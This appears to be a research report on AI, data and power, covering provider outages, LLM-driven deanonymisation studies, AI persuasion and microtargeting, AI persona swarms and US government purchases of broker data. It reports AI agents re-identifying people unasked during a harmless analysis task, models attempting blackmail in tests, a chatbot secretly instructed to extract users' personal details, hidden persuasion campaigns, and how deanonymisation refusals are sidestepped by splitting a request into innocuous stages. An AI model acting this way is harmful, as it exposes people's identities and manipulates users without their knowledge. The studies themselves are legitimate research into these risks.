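Large providers can afford security teams that a small hospital cannot, and they can repair every customer's system at once. In early 2021, attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software on tens of thousands of servers that organisations ran themselves. Exchange Online, which Microsoft runs, did not have those flaws. This is good evidence that central management can help, but because both systems are Microsoft products, it is little help in judging whether using many different products would be safer.

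Running systems in-house can also create a single point of failure. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre shut down more than 600 public systems and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no outside backup. Ukraine, by contrast, copied government records to foreign cloud providers in 2022 as Russia invaded. Russian missiles hit a government data centre early in the war, but the copies abroad were out of reach.

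*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) argued that a monoculture can make some attacks less likely, because experts can work out one safe configuration for everyone. Software makers can also vary how each copy arranges its memory, so that an attack on one copy may fail on another. That variation would not have helped CrowdStrike's customers, whose machines all received the same faulty file from a supplier they trusted.

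The evidence supports moving a small, badly run system to a large provider, but it doesn't establish anything like a fiftyfold improvement in reliability. Large providers have also had serious security failures, including a 2023 breach in which Chinese hackers read American officials' email.

### Accidents and power

CrowdStrike did not choose who lost service, made no demands, and could not quickly restore the machines it had crashed. Its share price fell by about a third within weeks, and Delta sued it. That outage, Amazon's, and the failures of November 2026 are evidence of fragility. Someone can turn such fragility into leverage only if they can cause or prolong an outage and credibly offer to end it. Criminals did this in 2021. They locked Colonial Pipeline's computers, the company shut down its main fuel pipeline, and it paid them about $4.4 million.

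The Khan and Nayara cases come closer to showing that providers have power over their customers, since in both a customer lost service because of who they were. But Nayara regained its accounts within days, and the court began looking for another supplier, so neither case suggests that a provider could dictate what its customers do. SpaceX has more leverage because Ukraine cannot replace Starlink in time for the next battle.

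A deliberate outage could also be worse than the accidental ones described here. In each accident, the provider's engineers were trying to end the outage as fast as they could, whereas someone who had taken over the provider's systems would be working against them.

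## What can AI systems work out from scattered personal records?

Removing names from a set of records often fails to hide the people in it, because a few ordinary facts can single someone out. Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) used the 1990 census to estimate that 87 per cent of Americans probably had a unique combination of postcode, sex and date of birth. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* put the figure at 63 per cent using the 2000 census. Narayanan and Shmatikov's *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (2008) examined film ratings from 500,000 Netflix subscribers, which the company had published without names. According to Schneier on Security's *Why "Anonymous" Data Sometimes Isn't* (2007), which discusses an early version of the work, eight ratings could single out 99 per cent of the records, even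 if two were wrong and the dates were up to two weeks out. In 2013 de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in place and time singled out 95 per cent of the people in a set of mobile phone records. The figure varies by place, and *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* puts it at nearly 75 per cent for Shenzhen, China.

Deanonymisation means finding the real person behind a record or account that carries no name. It requires both a unique record and a second source that reveals the name. Sweeney matched medical records to a list of 54,805 voters. Sex, birth date and the area's five postcodes could combine in 365,000 ways, so most voters would have had a combination to themselves. Narayanan and Shmatikov used public reviews on the Internet Movie Database as their second source.

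Both attacks needed tables with matching columns, such as film, rating and date. People reveal far more in ordinary prose, but until recently only a patient human could piece the clues together.

### From posts to a name

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could replace a human investigator in identifying people from their online posts. The researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so their identities were known. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and personal web addresses. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person, at a cost of $1 to $4 a profile. It identified 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name in nearly all the other cases.

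Precision is the share of an attacker's guesses that are correct, here 226 out of 251, or 90 per cent. Recall is the share of findable people whom the attacker correctly identifies, here 226 out of 338, or 67 per cent. An attacker who guesses only when the evidence is very strong will usually have higher precision but lower recall.

The agent relied on an outside search engine, which made it hard to tell how much the language model contributed. For a cleaner test, the researchers built a four-stage system and used it to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users.

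1. Extract: a language model condenses each person's posts into a short profile of their jobs, interests and so on.
2. Search: software turns each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings, and picks the 100 candidates closest to the target.
3. Reason: one model chooses the best candidate or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
4. Calibrate: the stronger model gives each match a confidence score, and the attacker throws away matches below a chosen cut-off.

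With the cut-off set for 99 per cent precision, the system had a recall of 45.1 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for an older method adapted from the Netflix attack. Without the reasoning stage, in which a model compares the candidates, the system's recall was only 4.4 per cent, so that stage accounted for most of the gain.

That comparison favours the new system, because Narayanan and Shmatikov designed their method for ratings and the test applied it to 332 skills, employers and similar attributes. A fairer test used the films that Reddit users discussed in different forums. At 99 per cent precision, the new system matched 2.8 per cent of users and the older method matched none. The new system's share rose to 17 per cent among users who had mentioned at least ten of the same films in both places, so people who post a lot are much easier to find.

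### Results on harder cases

Lermen and colleagues warn that their edited Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Someone who links to a LinkedIn page from a forum is not trying to hide their identity, and probably mentions employers and projects freely. The editing also left in universities, colleagues' names and local businesses. When the researchers tried the agent on 36 Reddit users who had posted in a careers forum, it identified only nine, probably because many of the users' comments were too generic.

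Results for people who really were anonymous are less certain. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with identifying details removed. Lermen's team ran their agent on 33 of the scientists interviewed and judged that it had named nine correctly and two wrongly, but had no list of right answers to check against. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 interviews and kept only names that came up repeatedly in separate runs, which left 43 people, or 3.4 per cent.

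To get a test with known answers, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had answered questions from the public on Reddit. The five best set-ups identified 47 to 48 per cent of these people. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Without searching the web, three open-weight models identified 15 to 28 per cent from their training alone. On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51 per cent of professors but 6 per cent of actors. This may be because a professor's employer and specialism can fit just one person, while an actor shares each credit with a large cast.

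General-purpose agents can also repeat the older attacks without specially written software. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents two slightly inaccurate film ratings and asked them to find the matching Netflix record among 1,000. GPT-5 succeeded 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.0 per cent for the original method and 53.3 per cent for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, every method succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time.

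Ko's team also picked out 40 promising search histories from an archive that AOL released in 2006, and confirmed the identities of ten people whom an agent had named. Identifying the person behind a history links them to every search in it, including any about an illness, a debt or a divorce, which could give someone leverage over them.

An agent may identify people even when nobody has asked it to. In another experiment, Ko and colleagues gave agents two tables of customers and a harmless business question, such as whether people who write reviews spend more. One customer appeared in both tables, anonymously in one of them. Claude 4.5 linked the two records in 77 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 13 per cent. Each table had only ten rows, so accidental matches would probably be rarer in a real database.

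### Guessing personal traits

An attacker may be able to infer personal details from comments that don't name the writer. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked language models to infer eight attributes, including age, income and location, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. In one of their illustrations, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", which hints at the commuter's location because this traffic manoeuvre is used particularly in Melbourne. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5 per cent of the attributes, ranging from 62.5 per cent for income to 97.8 per cent for sex. The researchers estimate that the model cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers.

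An answer counted as right if it matched the researchers' label. They had labelled the profiles by reading the same comments and sometimes searching the web, without asking the users. The test also left out anything the researchers could not work out with reasonable confidence, so it used only 1,066 of a possible 4,160 labels (eight attributes for each of 520 people). GPT-4 could therefore read clues almost as well as a careful person and far more cheaply, but the result does not show that it could work out 85 per cent of these facts about a typical user.

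A chatbot can also steer a conversation to draw out personal details. Staab's team simulated one with secret instructions to learn where users lived and their age and sex, and it guessed correctly 59 per cent of the time. However, GPT-4 also played the users, so real people might reveal more or less.

### Defences

Deleting the obvious clues from someone's writing only partly prevents AI systems from inferring personal details. A commercial anonymiser reduced GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location from about 86 to 55 per cent. Accuracy didn't fall further because indirect clues can remain after place names are removed, such as a mention of a hook turn, a driving manoeuvre associated with Melbourne.

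Wen and Li compared several defences on 143 of their artificial interviews. They chose interviews that at least one model had already solved, so the starting figure is higher than in their main test.

| Defence | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| Masking them and paraphrasing the rest | 45.9% |
| Cutting passages that a specially trained model marks as revealing | 35.1% |
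| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Telling the attacking model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

The averages overstate how well masking works, because an attacker can try several models. After masking, at least one model still identified 85.3 per cent of the people. False details protect people better but make the interview less useful to honest readers.

The instruction in the last row had the largest effect, but it protects people only if whoever runs the model leaves it in place, and an attacker with an open-weight model can delete it. In 37 per cent of the cases where models obeyed and withheld a name, they had already found it in their search results. Refusals are also easy to get around. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) found that models typically rejected only blunt requests to deanonymise an author. Lermen's system doesn't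 need to make such a request, because each of its stages looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

Most methods of disguising text treat each post separately, although an attacker can read them all together. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) proposes rewriting an account's whole history instead. This might suit someone releasing a dataset, but it can't change copies of the original posts that others have already made.

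### Rare targets and false matches

Even an accurate test for a rare trait can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose an agency wants to find 1,000 people in a population of a million, and its test catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The test would correctly flag 900 people and wrongly flag 9,990, so about 92 per cent of the people flagged would be false matches.

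true matches: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

false matches: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

Recall is 90 per cent, but precision is about 8 per cent, because only 900 of the 10,890 people flagged are targets. If half the population were targets, the same test would have a precision of about 99 per cent.

In Lermen and colleagues' main tests, every target had a match to find, which is the easiest case. They also estimated what would happen if only one target in 10,000 had a match, and concluded that a version of their system would still find about 9 per cent of the matches at 90 per cent precision. That would require the system to wrongly name a match for only about one in a million of the people without one. But the researchers tested it on just 5,000 such people. Even if it made no mistakes, its true error rate could be several hundred times higher than that, so this estimate deserves little weight.

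A second test can remove many of the false matches. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, 810 true matches and about 100 false ones remain, and precision rises to 89 per cent. However, two models that read the same posts will often make the same mistakes, so a good second test needs different evidence, such as a phone's location history.

AI systems also name real people in some false matches. In Wen and Li's tests, the right name sometimes appeared in the search results but the model chose another answer. In about four-fifths of those cases, it named a specific person who had nothing to do with the interview.

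### Predicting what will happen to someone

Predicting how someone's life will turn out is much harder than working out who they are. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The organisers gave 160 teams thousands of facts about each of roughly 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

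The best models explained about 20 per cent of the variation between families in grades and material hardship, and only about 5 per cent in the other four outcomes. A simple model using four facts did almost as well. Accuracy scores can hide such poor results. Only 6 per cent of the families used to train the models had been evicted, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, so a model that predicted no evictions would be right about 94 per cent of the time.

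Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions failed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). Some important events happened after data collection ended, and some important facts were not covered by the surveys. More data could help with the missing facts but not with the later events.

Later work has used much larger datasets. In 2023 Savcisens and colleagues published life2vec, a model that treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. They trained it on Danish government records of health, jobs, income and addresses for millions of people. It predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years with about 78 per cent accuracy, on a measure that gave equal weight to those who died and those who survived. It did better than the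 methods they compared it with. But few people of that age die in any four years. If 1 per cent do, and the model is 78 per cent accurate for both groups, only about 3.5 per cent of the people it flags would die in that time.

Language models can also make predictions about people from their writing. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used short essays by British children born in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and later education. The predictions were about as accurate as those based on teachers' assessments, and more accurate than those based on genetic data. Even with all three sources combined, most of the variation in how far people went in education remained unexplained.

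An insurer or lender can still profit from weak predictions, just as an advertiser can from inaccurate broker lists. Pressuring a particular person usually takes a fact about their present or past, such as an affair or a debt, which records can reveal without any prediction. Daily routines are also far more regular than careers. In 2010 Song and colleagues estimated from phone records that an ideal algorithm could predict a person's whereabouts up to 93 per cent of the time.

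### Is a private store of data still an advantage?

AI systems can cheaply infer personal information from public text, which lets outsiders learn some things that once required a platform's own records or a private detective. An attempt costs $1 to $4 per profile, so a stalker could target one person for that price. Trying a million accounts would cost $1 million to $4 million, which a large company or an intelligence agency could easily afford. Open-weight models do about as well at this task as the leading companies' models, so keeping the best models private would not prevent this use.

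This reduces the advantage of holding a private store of records mainly when the targets write a lot in public. Wen and Li found that when a page about the right person appeared in the search results, the model named that person in 91 per cent of cases. But even the best set-up found such a page for only 53 per cent of the interviews. Someone who has never posted anything will be hard to find this way, though their phone company still has a record of where their phone has been.

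Companies with private stores of data also have easier ways to match records. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, point out that the booming trade in links between companies' databases mostly relies on matching scrambled versions of phone numbers and email addresses, not on clever deanonymisation. Scrambling the same address in the same way always gives the same result, so two companies can find their shared customers without inferring anything. These matches are much more reliable than a language model's guesses based on writing.

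Public and private records are most useful together. Suppose an anonymous blogger has been criticising a mining company, and a language model uses the posts to narrow the author down to twelve people. A broker's location data might show that only one of them was in the town described in a particular post on the day it was published. The posts alone would have left the company with twelve candidates, and it could not have identified the blogger from the location data alone because it would not have known whom to look for. Better inference can therefore make private records more valuable to whoever already holds them, though it also lets others do more without such records.

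## Does personal data make AI systems more persuasive?

An AI system with personal data about someone might change that person's mind by tailoring its arguments to them. This differs from the blackmail that AI models have attempted in tests, because a person can ignore an argument without penalty. Claims about AI persuasion often conflate three questions: how persuasive a system is without information about the person, how much personal data adds, and whether people who change their survey answers also change their behavior.

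Suppose a chatbot persuades 10 of every 100 residents to say they support a new tram line. With access to their ages and jobs, it persuades 11, two of whom write to the council. The headline "Personalised AI persuades 11 per cent of people" would be accurate, but it would leave out that personal data added only one person and that only two of the 11 wrote to the council.

### From Facebook likes to Cambridge Analytica

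In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published a model that predicted personal traits from the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers. Given one gay man and one straight man, it distinguished between them correctly 88 per cent of the time. Personality is harder to predict. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a pooled analysis of earlier studies, in which predictions from people's online traces had correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 with the five main personality traits. Even a correlation of 0.40 explains only 16 per cent of the variation between people (0.40 squared), so an advertiser who relies on these predictions will often misjudge individuals.

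In 2017, Sandra Matz, Kosinski and colleagues tested whether personality predictions based on Facebook likes were accurate enough to help sell products. In one experiment, they wrote separate Facebook ads for extraverts and introverts on behalf of a beauty retailer, and aimed both versions at women whose likes suggested one personality or the other. Across their experiments, ads that matched the person's predicted personality got up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases. But the beauty ads reached about 3.1 million people and led to only 390 purchases, so a 50 per cent advantage meant roughly 50 extra sales per million people. Dean Eckles and two colleagues also pointed out that Facebook's software, rather than chance, had decided which users in each audience saw which ad, so the people who saw matching ads may have been more likely to buy anyway.

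Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, claimed it could use similar methods to win votes. It obtained data from a personality-quiz app that collected records on its users and their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner, searched the company's offices and reported in 2020 that its methods were mostly standard commercial ones and that some of the company's own staff had doubted their accuracy. She also found that the company had taken no part in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries, although *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) still lists the referendum among its targets. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that the company had deceived Facebook users about the data it was collecting, which is a separate issue from whether its ads worked. The scandal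 is very weak evidence that anyone used personal data to swing an election, though it is strong evidence that such data could easily leave Facebook.

Later work suggests that personality matching does have some effect. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, used ChatGPT to rewrite political ads for different personalities and found the matched ads slightly more persuasive than generic ones. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that pop-up warnings did not eliminate this advantage.

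### How persuasive is AI without personal data?

Until recently, AI systems seemed to be about as persuasive as people, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. Newer systems were more persuasive than people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more.

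The AI systems' advantage over human debaters seems to come from volume, which doesn't require personal data about the listener. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

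When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human was no longer detectable.

### How much do personal data add?

To measure what personal data add, researchers have to compare a personalised message with a good generic one. Ben Tappin and colleagues did this in 2023, without language models. They first tested a set of political ads on a large sample, then trained software to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person. In their main study, this targeting was at least 70 per cent more persuasive, on average, than the other strategies they tried, including showing everyone the ad that had tested best overall. But using more than one fact about each person brought no further gain, and the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues, an immigration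 bill. On the other, a universal basic income, even randomly chosen ads changed opinions, according to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026).

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, used GPT-4 to tailor political messages to individual readers. They showed 8,587 Americans a message of about 200 words on one of four issues. Some messages used between one and nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion and party. Others used false facts, and generic messages used none. The generic messages moved opinions by 6.20 points, the correctly targeted ones by 4.83 and the wrongly targeted ones by 3.12. The gap between the generic and correctly targeted messages could easily be due to chance, and giving GPT-4 more facts made no clear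 difference.

Tappin's team had data on which ads worked on whom, whereas GPT-4 had to infer this from demographics. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that its inferences may have been poor, or that it may have written to a stereotype of the group. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with their critics that testing one model with one style of prompt cannot settle the question.

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British participants. In some conversations, the model received the person's starting opinion and their explanation of it. In others, the researchers had trained the model on such data and nine further facts about each person. Personal data made conversations 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no method of using it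 added more than 1 point. Other changes tested in the study increased persuasion more.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having software pick the most persuasive of several draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

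The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personal data accounted for about a twentieth of the effect. The changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts.

### The 81 per cent figure

People who believe that personal data matter a great deal often cite a much larger figure from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 900 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, education, job status and politics. With this information, GPT-4 raised by 81.2 per cent the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent.

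That figure compares personalised GPT-4 with human opponents who had no personal data, so it combines the effect of the AI with the effect of the data. GPT-4 without personal data raised the odds by 21.9 per cent over the same humans. The contribution of the data is the ratio between the two:

1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49, or about 49 per cent higher odds

The original article called this difference statistically significant, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* (2026) that they had miscalculated and that it was not. The plausible range runs from 3 per cent lower odds to 128 per cent higher. The mistaken reading still circulates in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which gives 81.2 per cent as the gain from personalisation alone.

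When compared correctly, the two studies conflict much less than they seem to. Salvi's team had 150 debates of each type, too few to tell a trivial benefit from a very large one, while the British study was big enough to detect an effect of half a point. Some of the difference may still be real. Salvi's team told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right argument for the listener may have mattered more. A chatbot that can make twenty claims will probably include one that suits the listener anyway. It can also learn what people care about from their replies, even if it starts with no personal data about them.

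The evidence therefore supports a small average gain from demographic facts and stated opinions. It doesn't rule out a larger gain from richer records, because none of these experiments gave a model someone's location history or years of their private messages. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to how people use assistants. For five days, 992 people asked chatbots for advice, and some of the chatbots drew on earlier conversations or an intake survey. Personalisation changed how participants sought advice and shared information, which could affect how dependent people become on chatbots, but the chatbots were not set up to persuade them of a particular view.

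### Do people act differently?

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, because people can change a survey answer without committing to anything. In the larger of two experiments, people were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign after a conversation with an AI system than after a conversation about something neutral.

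The versions of the chatbot that changed the most opinions differed from those that collected the most petition signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. Facts and evidence worked well for changing opinions but were the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. This suggests a use for personal data that the wording experiments could not detect. A campaign with good records could find supporters who have not yet acted and focus on them, even if it sends them all the same message.

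AI systems can also raise money. In the study with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and had either Claude or a professional fundraiser ask them to donate it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus require little commitment, and the researchers had paid people to have the conversations, so these results are weak evidence about how someone would vote or spend their savings.

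The few studies that measured people's behaviour found little benefit from personalisation. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a trial of chatbots meant to encourage green behaviour. Tests on simulated users suggested that personalised versions would do much better, but real people behaved no differently with them than with the generic ones.

### A chatbot people already use

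All of these participants knew which subject they were there to discuss. Velez and colleagues tested persuasion hidden inside an ordinary assistant. They built a chatbot like ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. Those who already used AI could bring over a profile from their old assistant. After four weeks, the researchers secretly set the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

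An eight-week hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Another group had a single open argument with a chatbot at the end, which moved their opinions by 0.49 points. If the survey had been a referendum, the hidden campaign would have shifted about 1 per cent of votes (with a plausible range from slightly below zero to nearly 4 per cent), compared with 21 per cent for the open argument.

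In the hidden campaign, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of users never encountered it, even after the researchers added prompts about economic news. Limited exposure doesn't fully explain the weak effect, because even among users who encountered an argument, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open campaign. The hidden arguments were also much shorter than the open ones. Users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although they hadn't used it less.

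Hiding its intent also made a chatbot less persuasive in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 61 per cent of people chose a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted it freely. Telling people about the sponsorship reduced this only slightly, to 55.5 per cent, while telling the chatbot to hide its intent reduced it to 40.7 per cent.

### Many personas, one operator

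An operator without a popular chatbot could instead create thousands of fake people. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little supervision. Older botnets were easier to catch because their accounts posted similar things at similar times.

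The main danger they describe is a false appearance of agreement, which doesn't require any single message to be persuasive. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think. If forty apparently unconnected members of a parents' forum express doubts about the local election office, a reader may take these for forty independent judgements when one operator runs all the accounts. Personal data would help the operator choose the forum and make the accounts sound as if they belonged there. Swarms could also harass a journalist or politician until they withdrew from public life, without convincing anyone.

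Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and the evidence from real campaigns is mixed. They cite a study of Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, which found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposure and found no effect on opinions or turnout. Human staff ran that operation, so AI could make a similar one cheaper and more convincing, but it would still have to reach people outside a small, already partisan audience. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations that used its models, and most of those operations attracted few real readers. However, *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that studies of average effects can miss effects on the groups a campaign targets.

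Some campaigns may not need human readers. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, and Schroeder and colleagues think it is aimed at the software that collects text for training language models.

In the closest thing to a field test of AI personas, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts, without authorisation, on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The test ran in 2024 and 2025. One version guessed each poster's age, sex, politics and other traits from their past comments. According to the researchers' draft, its comments changed the poster's mind 18 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a version that did no profiling. Both did several times better than the forum's human users. The researchers dropped their plans to publish after the forum's moderators objected,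 so these figures deserve some caution, but they fit the pattern from the paid experiments, in which the AI was persuasive and the profile added very little.

### Scarce attention and rival messages

The main reason to doubt that persuasion will give anyone great power is that attention is scarce and opponents respond. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. It found that about 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 per cent asked for a recommendation on how to vote. If two parties each use AI to move opinion by 3 points in opposite directions, the two effects roughly cancel out. This helps explain why a 2018 review by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman of 49 field experiments found that campaign contact had an average effect of about zero on people's choice of candidate in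 American general elections.

A company that controls a dominant channel is in a different position, because opponents may be unable to reply inside it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. That attempt was too clumsy to go unnoticed, but a subtler one might affect a close race. Suppose half of voters use the same chatbot, and a hidden campaign moves 1 per cent of them from one side to the other. One side gains half a point and the other loses half a point, so the margin changes by a full point. However, Velez and colleagues could not distinguish their 1 per cent estimate from zero, and they chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views.

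The maker of an AI model also has power over the campaigns that use it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides can buy the most persuasive model, its maker decides which positions it will argue for. The rival messages would then not cancel out, and the maker would not need any voter's personal data to exert this power.

Outsiders could catch much of this steering by regularly asking chatbots the same questions and comparing the answers, as Velez and colleagues suggest. Personal data could make that harder, because a provider with good records on its users might steer only undecided voters in a few districts, and an auditor's test accounts might never receive the altered replies. For now, someone who distrusts an answer from ChatGPT can ask Gemini the same question, but that is a weak safeguard against steering that most users never suspect.

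## Has surveillance data given governments more power over people?

Governments already use AI to search mass records, and they can arrest the people they find, so their experience is the closest thing to a test of whether such records produce power. There is fairly good evidence that data help governments identify individual opponents, but much weaker evidence that data keep a government in office.

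### The warrant gap

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that investigators need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. A judge can issue a warrant only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Prosecutors in the case had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's locations with a court order that required less proof.

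The ruling concerned records that the government had demanded. Intelligence agencies read it narrowly and kept buying similar records from brokers, according to EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023). They treated data on open sale as public information that required no warrant. An agent who wants to know where a phone was last month may therefore need a judge's approval to get the data from Verizon but be able to buy it from a broker without one.

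Senator Tom Cotton defends the FBI's purchases from data brokers, arguing that the bureau should be free to buy what anyone else can buy. He compares the data to rubbish left on the kerb, which the Supreme Court let police search in 1988. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, instead compares the purchases to agents paying a landlord for the key to a tenant's flat. FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on ‘data broker loophole’ used by FBI* (2026) reports both arguments. The landlord comparison seems closer, because people know when they have put out their rubbish, but few know that a weather app has passed on their location. Cotton is right that private buyers can get the same data, but only the government can use it to imprison someone.

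### What agencies buy

In January 2022, a panel of advisers told the director of national intelligence that the intelligence agencies had for years not known how much "commercially available information" they were buying (ODNI, 2022). The government uses this term for data that anyone can buy. The panel also warned that phone data could identify every person at a protest (Biometric Update, *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans’ phone location data*). In January 2024, Senator Ron Wyden revealed that the National Security Agency was buying records of Americans' internet connections.

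The agencies adopted a common framework for such purchases in May 2024. In March 2026 FedScoop reported that it was unclear whether the framework was still in place, but two months later U.S. Space Force's *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026) still applied it. In September 2026 the director's office published its first report on the purchases, with statistics on how much sensitive data the agencies buy and on some of the uses and spending. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, argues that the report widened the transparency gap between the spy agencies and federal law enforcement, and that law enforcement should now have to disclose what it buys and how it uses the data. The gap matters because Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and similar agencies have far more power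 over people living in the United States than most spy agencies do.

Most of what the public knows about law enforcement's data purchases comes from questions in Congress. In March 2026 Wyden asked the FBI's director, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel replied that the bureau did buy commercially available information and that it had produced "some valuable intelligence". The Washington Times (2026) treated this as an admission that the FBI buys location data, and contrasted it with what Patel's predecessor told Congress in 2023. The FBI denies that Patel said this. His answer is good evidence that the bureau buys personal data, but it doesn't establish which kinds.

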